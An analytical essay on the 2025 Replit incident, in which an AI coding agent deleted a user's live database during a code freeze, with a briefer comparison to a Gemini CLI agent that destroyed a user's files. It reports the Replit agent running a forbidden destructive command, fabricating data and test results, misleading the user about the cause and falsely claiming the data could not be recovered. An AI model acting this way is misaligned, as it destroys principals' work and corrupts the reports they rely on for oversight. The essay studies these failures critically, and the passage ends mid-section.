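# AI agents' ownership of their own errors: the Replit production database deletion

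## The July 2025 database deletion and the evidence for it

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had already ordered a stop to all changes. The agent wrongly said the data could not be recovered, but Replit's own recovery feature restored the database a day later. Lemkin had been posting about the project daily on the social network X, and his post announcing the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views. Two days after that post, Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted the data.

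An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running commands, as well as write text. Its mistakes can therefore destroy things, whereas a chatbot's mistake is usually a wrong sentence. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, here mainly Lemkin. People who own an error acknowledge it truthfully, disclose it without being asked, repair what they can and bear some of the loss. It is hard to say how much of this applies to an agent, which can write a moving apology without any sacrifice and has nothing of its own to give up. Lemkin's case is useful for examining this question because he published parts of the conversation, which contain both a lavish confession and plain falsehoods.

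### Lemkin, Replit and the application

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community and events business for founders of subscription software companies, and invests in such companies from Palo Alto. Replit, founded in 2016, is based in Foster City, California. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* noted with some irony that Replit's website advertised "the safest place for vibe coding". Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. The AI makes most of the technical decisions, and the user judges the result by trying it out, often without reading the code.

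Lemkin first built a rough clone of an existing AI app, which took a few hours. He then began a second project, "this time for real", as he put it in SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, a post from around 12 July. After two and a half days and $200, he guessed he was 5 to 10 per cent done. He wanted to make a product that people would pay for, entirely inside Replit and without a developer. In SaaStr's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the vibe coding bill*, he gave himself even odds of succeeding. By then he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly subscription.

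The application was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to the opening of a Fast Company interview with Replit's chief executive, reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

### One database, and a freeze in writing

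A production database holds an application's live data. Programmers ordinarily work on a separate development copy, so that a bad command ruins only test records. Lemkin assumed Replit worked this way, but at the time the preview, the test version and the live application all used the same database, according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German technology news site heise. Any command the agent ran during development therefore also ran on the real records. Lemkin later said in SaaStr's *Why Vibe Coding Is on Fire But Also Can't Be Trusted* that vibe coding platforms share one database for speed, "which is magic when you start".

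The second weakness was that nothing enforced the code freeze. A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the code or data without explicit permission, usually declared before a release or during a delicate operation. A software company can enforce one with access controls that reject any change. Lemkin's freeze existed only as written instructions in replit.md, a file of project instructions for the agent, which told it to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent could still run commands that violated those instructions. Replit also had no chat-only mode, so to discuss plans during the freeze, Lemkin had to use an agent that could still alter the database.

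The command at the centre of the case was `npm run db:push`. The program npm manages JavaScript projects, and `npm run` starts a script that the project has saved under a short name. A script named `db:push` conventionally makes the connected database match the table layout described in the code. This is routine on a development copy, but on a live database it can drop whatever no longer fits the layout, along with the records inside. Nobody has published the script from Lemkin's project, so whether and how it emptied the tables remains a guess.

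Replit offered a rollback feature to protect against such accidents, which returns an application to a saved earlier state. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback also reverses database changes.

### Nine days in July

*Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Gil's report for Gizmodo, dates the first incidents to day four of the project, well before the deletion. By then the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own to fix bugs and replacing the company's real data with fake entries. It had also generated false reports, added invented people to the system, and built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the system appear to work. On day seven it described its own conduct as "lazy and deceptive" and apologised.

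Lemkin was still enthusiastic after this. He published his post about the bill that same week and called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. But he wrote that on Thursday 17 July the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". It had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and it had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check that one small piece of a program works as it should. According to heise, one report on the system's performance falsely showed almost everything working. Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter, which went to Replit's staff, and complained that even this was full of half-truths.

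Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* dates this letter to the day before Lemkin found that the database was gone, so the letter concerned the fake data. Some retellings leave the impression that it was an apology for the deletion, but the agent's statements about the deletion are a separate set of messages.

On Friday 18 July, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in and that something had since cleared the data. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes it as saying "but now the database appears empty". Lemkin posted that there would be hell to pay if Replit had deleted it. When he pressed the agent, it said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission during the freeze, after seeing what looked like an empty database. Lemkin wrote on X that Replit had gone "rogue during a code freeze and shutdown".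 At his request, the agent rated the severity of its action 95 out of 100. It also told him that a rollback could not work and that there were no automatic backups.

In the same thread, Lemkin wrote that he "caught it" after a batch-processing job broke down and he pressed the agent for the reason. Athrappully (2025) quotes the line in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The line directly follows a complaint that the agent had lied about unit tests, so it may only describe how he caught that lie, not how he discovered the deletion.

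On Saturday 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked after all, but he did not say who performed it. Fortune and Gil credit Lemkin, while the Fast Company article says Replit recovered the data. Hackaday incorrectly reported that there was no rollback and that everything was lost.

Lemkin went back to building the same day. On Sunday 20 July he tried again to impose a freeze, and wrote that the agent broke it seconds after he posted that a freeze could not be enforced. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test would not delete a database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents these posts in order and is the most useful single account of the sequence.

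Also on 20 July, Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded on X. He called the deletion unacceptable, promised Lemkin a refund and announced changes to the platform, starting with the separation of development and live databases. He wrote that he had contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning, as soon as he saw the post. By 22 July Lemkin was using Replit again because he thought rival platforms would not be much better.

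Reports differ on whether the deletion fell on day eight or day nine because they count from different starting dates. Gil has Lemkin's posts starting on 11 July, which makes Friday the 18th day eight. According to TechTarget, Lemkin called 13 July day four, which makes the 18th day nine. Tom's Hardware and Athrappully both use day nine. The calendar date is not in dispute, though it is the date on which Lemkin reported the loss. The hour the command ran is not public.

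### What was lost

The usual figures for the deleted records are 1,206 executives and a little over 1,196 companies. The agent gave both when Lemkin questioned it. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, repeats them in its own account of the incident and so evidently accepts them, but nobody outside the company has counted the records. In the same message, the agent said it had destroyed "months of work", which cannot be right for a nine-day-old project unless it includes time spent gathering the contacts. The record counts are more believable because an agent with database access could have looked them up, but they come from the same message as a claim that looks invented.

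Heise reports that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr's account says the deletion came after more than 100 hours of vibe coding. By that account, 100 hours is the time he had invested, and the rollback restored most of the work. He permanently lost whatever he had added after the saved state, plus a day or two to alarm, and no one has put a number on either. Lemkin's own figures are also loose. SaaStr's *Windsurf's Resurrection, the Orchestration Tax*, a recap of a podcast from the week of the deletion, says he did 80 hours of vibe coding "this weekend", which is more hours than a weekend contains.

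The word "production" needs qualifying. According to heise, Lemkin said the deleted data was real but the application was a demo. The Stack calls it a pet project for which "production" is "arguably a rather grand term", and the podcast recap puts him only about 10 per cent of the way to a commercial product after six days. The deletion did not bring a business to a standstill, as headlines about a company losing its database might suggest. Lemkin remarked on 22 July that it could have been much worse with a bigger company's database.

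This makes the incident less serious but has little bearing on how to judge the agent's conduct. Nothing published suggests that the agent treated the records as disposable. It had the same instructions it would have had for a live business, and it called the loss a catastrophe in its messages.

### How far to trust the accounts

The best evidence for the deletion is Masad's post, in which he wrote that "@Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". He had the most reason to dispute this and the best access to the platform's records. He also confirmed that backups existed and that users had complained about code freezes not holding, but he did not give the number of records deleted or confirm the agent's explanation of why it ran the command.

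The next source is Lemkin's posts. He wrote them as events happened, and several make him look credulous, both of which make the posts more believable. They are also selective. The Stack points out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events, and raises the possibility that he was "trolling for engagement". Masad confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin did not make it up, but the confirmation cannot show what Lemkin typed in the minutes before the command ran. A prompt such as "fix this" would change how the breach of the freeze looks.

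SaaStr's later accounts deserve a little more caution than the original thread. The one that lists the causes of the incident refers to "Lemkin" and "his executive database" in some places and to "we" in others, so Lemkin may not have written all of it. SaaStr has also since become a business partner of Replit and advertised a series of classes taught by Replit at its 2026 conference, though that is no reason to disbelieve its recent statements about Replit.

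The agent's own text is the most quoted evidence and needs the most careful handling. The Register and TechTarget call the screenshots apparent output, but Masad did not contest them, so they are good evidence of what the agent wrote, though poor evidence of what it did and worse evidence of why. For example, the agent gave two explanations on 18 July. In the first, it wrote that some unknown event had emptied the database before Lemkin came back. In the later one, it wrote that it ran its command because the database appeared empty. If so, the command cannot have caused the emptiness that prompted it. SaaStr's reading is that some queries came back empty, perhaps misleadingly, and the agent then wiped data that was still there. That is plausible, but it is also possible that an earlier command had already done the damage and the agent blamed the wrong command.

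Newspaper and magazine accounts add little except where the reporter spoke to someone involved, as Fortune did with Lemkin and Fast Company did with Masad. Some also contain errors. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* says the tool deleted a company's "entire codebase", and NDTV also reported that it deleted a code base, but the agent deleted data. Fortune calls Lemkin's project a software engineer's experiment, but the point was to build without a software engineer.

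One change in the retelling matters more because it alters the accusation against the agent. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent tried to cover up the deletion by fabricating reports and user data. The dates do not support this. Gil reports invented people in the system by day four, and Lemkin's complaint about fake data and fake reports concerns 17 July, the day before he found the database empty. On that timeline, the fabrications hid bugs. The evidence on whether the agent also concealed the deletion is in what it wrote on 18 July.

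The best-known detail, a database of 4,000 fictional people, probably also dates from before the deletion. The Register reports it from a video that Lemkin posted to LinkedIn and gives no date for the event. The detail appears next to Lemkin's remark that he felt differently about AI safety "after a weekend of vibe hacking". That could mean the weekend of the recovery, 19 and 20 July, but the previous weekend fits better. 20VC (2025), an investment podcast on which Lemkin is a regular, released its episode with him on 17 July, and the recap describes him as having just spent a weekend vibe coding. The invented people of day four also suggest that the database came first.

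Lemkin's eleven warnings may have been about making up data rather than about the code freeze. The Register quotes him as saying, "I explicitly told it eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this." The sentence follows the mention of 4,000 fictional people, so "this" most naturally means making up data. In the popular version, he told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to touch the database or the code, and it did so anyway. SaaStr's account also ties "eleven separate warnings in ALL CAPS" to the code freeze. The direct quotation, in its context, is better evidence than a later paraphrase, but the question remains open because The Register may have compressed what Lemkin said and SaaStr is his own company. Whatever the warnings were about, there is separate evidence that the agent broke the freeze, because its own messages quote the written instruction it violated.

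The agent's action log, which records the commands it ran and the output it received, would settle most of this. It would show when the data disappeared, which command removed it, and what information the agent had when it wrote that recovery was impossible. Neither Lemkin nor Replit has published the log. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", but none has surfaced in public. The Fast Company interview is the closest substitute.

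## Whether the agent lied about what it had done

Lemkin accused the agent of lying, and many headlines repeated the accusation, but the messages it covers do not all deserve the same verdict. The invented data and test results come closest to lies. The agent's message blaming an unnamed event for the empty database was misleading, though perhaps not on purpose. Its claim that recovery was impossible was most likely a confabulation, and it made the agent look worse than it was.

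### Lying and its relatives

On the usual definition, people lie when they assert something they believe is false to make someone else believe it. They mislead when they create a false belief by other means, often with a true statement that leaves out the important part. They confabulate when they produce a plausible false statement without knowing the truth or meaning to deceive, as some patients with memory disorders do. They assert without checking when they state something as fact that they could have verified but didn't, even if it happens to be true.

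Suppose a manager asks a database administrator whether last night's backup worked. If the administrator saw it fail and says yes, she is lying. If she says that it started at two but leaves out that it stopped halfway, she is misleading the manager. If she has no memory of the night and sincerely describes a successful backup because that is what normally happens, she is confabulating. If she says yes without opening the log on her desk, she is asserting without checking. Confabulation and failure to check often occur together, since people who look up the answer have less need to invent one.

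Belief and intent are hard to establish in a language model, and philosophers disagree about whether a model has either. A more practical approach is to check the agent's context, which is the text available to the model when it writes, including the conversation, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. If the context plainly showed a failed test and the agent reported a pass, the report misleads anyone who relies on it, as a lie would. If the context contained nothing on the question, the agent was not hiding the answer. This approach can give the wrong answer because a model may overlook a line in a long context. Many agent systems also drop or summarise older text in long sessions, so an agent may have no record of something it did earlier.

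The programmer Simon Willison's *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them, not debate linguistics* argues for the word "lie" because the public needs a plain warning that chatbots make things up. That is a good reason to use the word with newcomers. With an agent that runs commands, though, the difference between a lie and a mistake affects the remedy. Better documentation would help an agent that does not know how a recovery feature works, but it would not stop an agent from concealing a failed test.

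### The invented data and the test reports

The agent had created the fake entries itself, so unless that part of the work had dropped out of its context, it could tell without checking that these people did not exist. It is normal to invent records during development, for example to see how a page looks with 500 contacts. This becomes deception when someone presents the records as real or uses them to hide a fault, and Lemkin accused the agent of hiding faults. He had also objected to the practice before, and Hackaday describes him as battling to stop the system from generating synthetic data.

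The unit test is harder to judge because an agent's report that a test passed can be misleading in several ways. The agent may run the test, see it fail and report success, which would be a lie. It may report success without running the test. Or it may write a test so weak that a broken program passes it, which would make the report literally true but still misleading. Lemkin does not say in his posts which of these happened. The later breakdown of the batch job, which he mentions in the same thread, is consistent with all three.

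Replit's engineers later worked on a closely related fault. In *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, Zhong, Zhao and Carelli describe "Potemkin interfaces", features that look functional but are not. They addressed this by having Agent 3, a later version of the product, test its work by operating the application in a browser and running code. This suggests that agents have a recurring tendency to stop once a result looks finished. That can mislead a user as a lie would, even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

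The word "lie" still fits the invented data better than it fits any other part of the case, because the agent's own work contradicted what it reported. But The Register gives Lemkin's description of the fake reports without quoting them, and a report that labelled its figures as sample data would be much less serious. The evidence is not enough to decide which label fits the unit test.

### "Something happened"

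In its first message about the empty database, the agent wrote that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data", without saying who or what had cleared it. But the agent had been running commands on this database for days, which made it an obvious suspect.

Whether the message was a cover-up depends on when the agent ran `npm run db:push`. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's messages at greater length than most reports, and one detail in them complicates the usual story. The agent recalled that Lemkin had "immediately said" no and stop, but that it was "already too late". If so, Lemkin was in the conversation when the command ran, or arrived just after. This detail deserves more trust than the agent's account of its feelings, because Lemkin could immediately check it against his own messages.

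If the agent ran the command and then, in the same conversation, wrote that something had happened, the command was in its context, and leaving it out was misleading and close to a lie. If it ran the command in an earlier session that had dropped out of its context, it was guessing at a cause without looking for one. But by the agent's own later account, the database looked empty before it ran the command. If it also reported this before running the command, the message could not have been hiding the command and fairly described what the agent had found.

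The other detail is that the agent said the command had seemed safe because "Drizzle said 'No changes detected'". Drizzle is a code library that JavaScript programs use to work with databases. It prints that message when the tables already match the layout described in the code, so a push would change nothing. This strengthens the suspicion that an earlier command had emptied the database, though the message may have come from a different step, or the project's script may have done more than push the layout. Masad confirmed the deletion but did not name a command.

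"Misleading" is therefore the safest label for the message, at least in its effect on Lemkin. The message was a lie only if events happened in a particular order, and the agent's own text, if it suggests any order, suggests a different one. Whatever the order, the agent could have searched its conversation for commands that touched the database before it suggested a cause. Replit (2025) had also announced a "time travel" feature in May that let users move back through the versions of a project. The agent may not have been able to open this history itself, but it could have told Lemkin to look there.

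### The claim that recovery was impossible

In his 19 July post, which The Register quotes, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him that the rollback feature did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it "had destroyed all database versions".

The agent's statement about the feature was a mistake, and Masad gave a simple explanation for it. TechTarget reports him saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and no one has shown that anything in its context contradicted the claim. Replit's public guide did contradict it, but it is not known whether the agent could open that guide during Lemkin's session. Either way, the agent could have said that it did not know.

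However, missing documentation does not explain why the agent claimed to have destroyed the saved versions. To do that, it would have had to run a command that wiped them. The successful rollback showed that at least one usable version had survived, so the agent had confessed to something it had not done. This is the best evidence in the case against the view that the agent was covering its tracks, because an agent trying to protect itself would be unlikely to make up an extra offence. "Confabulation" describes the claim well, and the agent also made it without checking.

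According to SaaStr, the agent's false confession that it had permanently destroyed the records "nearly prevented data recovery" because Lemkin's side almost believed it.

Lemkin was less certain than the headlines suggested that the agent had lied about recovery. Fortune reports that he thought it had either fabricated the answer or not known about the recovery options. In a post that 80 Level quotes, he asked why Replit had "lied" (the quotation marks are his) and then why it had not known how the feature worked. The two questions conflict, because an agent that did not know how the feature worked was not lying about it.

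Replit preferred to call the problem hallucination, the industry's usual word for a model making things up. *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (The Cyber Express, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson calling it "an ongoing battle" that involved better prompts and grounding models in reliable context. This account suits the company because it treats a question about honesty as one about what information the agent had. It is probably right about the rollback claim, but much less convincing about the invented people, where the agent already had the information.

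### What Lemkin's accusation rests on

Lemkin's strongest statement is that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes it from a video he posted to LinkedIn, where he complained that the agent had been lying to him "all weekend". This seems to be the video in which he mentions the 4,000 fictional people, whom the agent probably made up before the deletion. If so, the admission is about fake data and is not evidence about what the agent wrote on 18 July.

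The bigger problem is that the claim about purpose rests at least partly on the agent's word. Accepting the admission requires trusting the agent's reports of its own intentions, but the admission is supposed to show that its reports are unreliable. The same applies to its description of itself on day seven as "lazy and deceptive". Admitting to a lie usually harms the person who does it, which is much of the reason to believe them. The agent faced no such harm, and it was answering an angry user who already believed it had been deceptive.

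Lemkin had better evidence that the agent had lied than its own admission. He described a run of fake data, fake reports and a false test result that continued after he told the agent to stop, and all of it made the work look better than it was. That pattern would be a reason for suspicion even without an admission. It does not prove intent, because a system that had learned to produce results that look successful would behave in much the same way. The rollback claim does not fit the pattern, because it made the agent's work look worse.

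The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* classes the intent in the case as "Unintentional". A machine assigned that label, which records whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, not whether the agent's messages were honest.

### Whether asking was a mistake

In August 2025, the journalist Benj Edwards used Lemkin's case in the Ars Technica article *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* to argue that users should not ask a model to explain its own errors. He argued that a model has no knowledge of its own workings, so its explanations only imitate the way people explain themselves. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* makes a similar argument and compares questioning a chatbot about itself to starting "a creative writing exercise".

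Edwards gives several reasons, and some are weaker than others when the model is an agent. One is that generation is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. This is a good reason to distrust any single explanation, but it is less of a problem when the answer is a line copied from a record, because the record stays the same and anyone can compare the copy with it.

Another reason is that a model has little information about the system around it. Edwards gives the example of ChatGPT, where separate moderation software can block a reply without the language model having any information about it. This fits the rollback claim well, since the recovery feature belonged to Replit's platform and the model had no information about it. But Replit could close this gap. According to SaaStr, Replit then gave the agent mandatory access to its internal documentation, so the agent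 should be able to look up the answer without relying on introspection.

The agent may have been responding to the user's wording. Edwards thinks that Lemkin's alarm "likely prompted a response that matched that concern", so that a worried question about recovery drew a gloomy answer. Nobody can confirm this for the rollback claim because, as The Stack points out, Lemkin has not published his exact prompts. Another exchange gives it some support. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission", during a freeze, and that question already contained most of what the agent went on to confess. But a liar who had been caught would also go from "something happened" to a full confession. The wording of the messages cannot show which explanation is right, but a timed record of the commands probably could.

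The conclusion that asking is a mistake goes too far for agents. A chatbot that has given a bad answer often has no record of how it produced that answer, but an agent has its action log, or the part still in its context. When the agent reports that it ran a certain command and received a certain output, it is reading text, which takes no more self-knowledge than reading somebody else's log. It may misread the text or leave something out, but the user can compare its report with the record. So it was reasonable for Lemkin to ask which commands had run. It was also reasonable to ask whether a rollback could work, provided that somebody then checked the answer. Edwards's argument is strongest for questions about why the agent did what it did.

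### "I panicked"

A log could confirm only part of the agent's best-known explanation. The agent wrote that it saw empty query results, that Drizzle had printed a message, and that it ran the command, all of which would leave a trace. It also wrote that it panicked and that it thought the operation was safe. If the agent wrote out its reasoning before acting, the log might contain a remark about safety, but it probably wouldn't show that the agent panicked.

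The explanation also has internal problems. Reading a tool's output and concluding that an operation is safe is not obviously panicking. And if "No changes detected" was the output of the push itself, it appeared after the command had run and cannot have been a reason for running it. We would expect both problems if the agent had put together a motive afterwards from the text in front of it and from the way people talk about their accidents. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent used the phrase "panicked instead of thinking" when Lemkin was probing for reasons.

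Research from the same year gives reason to doubt such explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced the internal steps of one of its models. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which is the explanation a person would give but not what had happened inside the model.

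Models also leave out real influences on their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Any remark about safety in the agent's log would therefore be useful but incomplete evidence of why it acted.

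Edwards's position looks too strong here, because these findings leave open the possibility that models have some access to their internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted the internal pattern for a concept, such as a particular word, inside a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Under the most favourable settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, which is more often than chance would explain but far too seldom to be reliable.

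A second experiment in the same paper is closer to Lemkin's situation. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal activity, but its explanation could still be made up. Opus 4 was one of the two models behind Replit's agent, which makes this unusually direct evidence about how far to trust that agent's explanations.

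The agent's explanation that it "panicked" could still have been roughly right. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains internal patterns that correspond to emotions and affect its behaviour. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on coding tasks it could not properly solve. Something comparable may have happened in Lemkin's session. But the researchers found these patterns by measuring the model's internals, which the agent could not do. If its explanation was right, that was through luck or some faint and unreliable access to its own internal states, so neither Lemkin nor the agent had good grounds for asserting it. The explanation was most likely a confabulation, and nothing suggests that the agent was holding back a truer one.

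### Gemini CLI, a week later

A similar accident involved much less that could be called lying. Gemini CLI is a Google tool that lets a Gemini model run commands on the user's computer. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) draws on a post-mortem that the user, product manager Anuraag Gupta, published on 25 July.

Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. Its command to create the folder failed, but it carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that does not exist renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last. Gupta concluded that the agent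 never made a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the disk after a command to see whether it worked.

The agent asserted, without checking, that the folder existed, and doing so served no purpose that anyone would want to conceal. Yet it confessed as extravagantly as the agent in Lemkin's case, writing of its "gross incompetence" and a catastrophic failure. An extravagant confession is therefore poor evidence that an agent deliberately lied.

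The agents also differed in how they came to declare the data lost. Gemini told Gupta that the files were gone only after it had tried to restore them and could not find them, though it was searching a folder that had never existed. There is no sign that Replit's agent attempted a recovery before it told Lemkin that none was possible.

### Checking before speaking

These cases support a rule that applies whether or not an AI agent can hold beliefs. An agent should check before making a claim about its own actions or about whether data can be recovered, and when it cannot check, it should say so. If Replit's agent had followed this rule, it would have looked for its own commands before writing that something had happened. It would also have told Lemkin, truthfully, that it did not know whether a rollback restores a database, and he would have gone to the documentation or to Replit's staff.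 The rule also covers the test reports, because an agent that has to show a test's output along with its verdict cannot easily report a pass that never occurred.

Claims about motives need different treatment because the agent usually has nothing to check them against. It can list what it had seen before it acted and leave the cause open. A user can verify "I ran the command after two queries came back empty," which is at least as informative as "I panicked."

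For users, the corresponding advice is to trust the action log over the agent's account. SaaStr drew this lesson from its own case, and recommends logging every action an agent takes and independently verifying anything it says about critical systems, especially backups. The platform has to write the log, because an agent that can generate a fake report can also generate a fake record of its work. If a user does rely on the agent to read the log, asking for the exact command, its output and the time is better than asking for a summary.

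Asking the agent how sure it is helps less. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, on a study of how well chatbots judge their own performance, advises that a chatbot's admission of low confidence is a good sign that its answer cannot be trusted. High confidence is not an equally good sign that the answer is right. Replit's agent told Lemkin flatly that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he restored one the next day.

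## What an honest admission of the error would have contained

When Lemkin found his database empty, he needed to know whether to keep working and whether the records could be recovered. The agent sent him several remorseful messages that left him wrongly believing the records were gone for good. A better admission would have been shorter and more specific, and in some respects would have admitted to less.

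### The parts of an acknowledgment

An acknowledgment is a true statement by an agent that it did a particular thing, that this was wrong, and what followed. For an accident with a database, it should cover six things:

- the act, described as a command or a specific change, with the time
- the author of the act ("I ran", where the agent at first wrote that "something happened")
- the instruction that the act broke
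- the effects that the agent has confirmed
- what the agent still doesn't know
- the cause, with no more confidence than the evidence allows

An agent can copy much of an honest admission from its action log. The gaps in its knowledge are harder to report, because the log doesn't list them. The agent has to work out what the user will ask next, such as whether a backup exists, and identify which of those questions it can't answer.

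Engineers have a similar duty. Under the US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, they "shall acknowledge their errors and shall not distort or alter the facts". The ban on distortion covers overstatement as well as concealment. An engineer who reports a repairable cracked beam as ruined has distorted the facts, and the client may replace it unnecessarily. Engineers must also include all relevant information in their reports and date them to show when the information was current. They may not exaggerate their responsibility for past work either, though that rule is surely aimed at boasting.

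The code applies only to people, since the society says in a closing note that real persons must perform professional services. But it still describes well what a client needs from someone who has made a mistake.

An Anthropic model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the confession; according to heise, Lemkin had switched to it from Opus 4. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, six months after the deletion, Anthropic asks the model to take ownership of its mistakes without self-flagellation. One way to apply this distinction to the agent's messages is to check whether removing a sentence would leave the user knowing less. Lemkin needed "I ran npm run db:push" to know what to look for in the log, but he would have lost no information without "I violated your explicit trust". An acknowledgment should include one plain statement that the act was wrong, and the agent's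 messages contained about half a dozen.

Going by its own account of events, the agent could have written something like this:

> The contacts tables are empty. During the freeze I ran `npm run db:push` on the live database without asking you, against the instructions in replit.md. That was wrong. My queries were returning no records before I ran it, so I can't yet tell whether this command removed them or something earlier did. The tables held records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. I don't know whether Replit's rollback restores databases, and I haven't checked.

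If the log showed that the empty queries came after the command, only the sentence about the cause would have to change.

### The apology letter

Lemkin made the opposite complaint about the letter he had the agent write to Replit's staff. According to Athrappully, he wrote that the agent "hid the worst facts in the first apology letter". The word "first" suggests there was more than one letter.

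Which facts he meant depends on the date of the letter. Tom's Hardware dates it to day eight of the project, which was 17 July according to TechTarget.

The deletion may have followed within hours. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the post that opened Lemkin's thread on 18 July, in which he describes the previous day. He got up early and rewrote the core pages with the agent by the end of the day, "And then -- it deleted our production database." By this account, the agent ran the command late on the 17th, and Lemkin reported it publicly on the 18th. The dates of these posts are not certain, perhaps because of time zones. LatestLY dates his post about the successful rollback to 18 July, while The Register dates it to the 19th.

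If both events fell on the same day, the letter could have come after the command. But Tom's Hardware describes Lemkin as still positive about Replit at the end of day eight, which is hard to imagine if he had just lost his database. The "worst facts" were therefore most likely the invented records and the false test report.

If Lemkin described the letter fairly, the agent apologized in it but left out much of what it had done. Lemkin had watched the agent work for a week, so he was well placed to notice what was missing, though reporters had only his word for it. The omission mattered more in a letter to Replit's staff than it would have in a message to Lemkin, who already knew the facts. The staff may not have known them, and they were the people who could fix the product.

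The request may be partly to blame. A model asked for an apology letter will tend to write mostly regret, because that is what such letters usually contain. If Lemkin had asked for a list of every record the agent had invented and every report that used them, he would have had something to check against the database. The day-seven admission that Gil reports, in which the agent called itself "lazy and deceptive", has the same weakness. It is a judgement on the agent's character, and a reader learns little from it about what the agent had done.

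### The confession

The agent's statements about the deletion contain much more. The agent made them only after Lemkin had discovered the loss and asked about it. The table compares the main statements with the other evidence.

| What the agent wrote | Part it supplies | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted the entire database without permission" | Act and author | Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data |
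| It ran `npm run db:push` | Act | Specific, and easy to check in the log |
| It broke the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" | Instruction | Lemkin could compare it with replit.md |
| It wiped 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | Effects | Plausible; Lemkin's company uses the same figures |
| It "destroyed months of work" | Effects | Wrong, unless it counts work from before the nine-day project |
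| It had destroyed every saved version of the database | Effects | Wrong, since the rollback worked |
| It "panicked" | Cause | The log could not confirm it |
| Its action rated 95 out of 100 for severity | None | The number has no scale |

The agent was most forthcoming about the instruction it had ignored. It named the file and quoted the rule. In a passage from The Stack's *The other side of the AI coding boom*, it also recalled the protections Lemkin had set up and concluded, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it."

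The agent's account was much less reliable on the effects. Nolan (2025) quotes its claim as "I destroyed months of work in seconds" in the Fortune report *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized*. The exaggeration then spread in the news, where 80 Level used "Months of Work" in its headline and reported as fact that Lemkin had spent months on the database.

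Some reports also say the agent deleted a "codebase". LatestLY quotes it as writing "database", the word used in the question it was answering, so the reports may have introduced the error. If the agent did write "codebase" somewhere, its confession wrongly said it had destroyed the program rather than the records.

Lemkin asked for the severity score, so the agent is not solely to blame for giving one, but it could have said that it had no scale to use. Software companies that grade incidents usually tie each grade to effects, such as how many customers lost service. On a scale like that, losing a demo application's records for about a day would not rank near the top.

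The overstatement in the agent's confession did some harm because Lemkin believed it. He told Nolan that, knowing what he knew afterwards, he would not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database". He would have challenged it and found out that "it was wrong". Since Masad confirmed the deletion, Lemkin presumably meant that the data was recoverable. A user who trusts a confession because it is so unflattering to the agent can abandon data that could be restored in a few minutes.

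### What the command could have done

The agent's explanation of the cause is the least convincing part of its confession. It blamed `npm run db:push`, but it also said that the database already looked empty and that Drizzle had reported "No changes detected".

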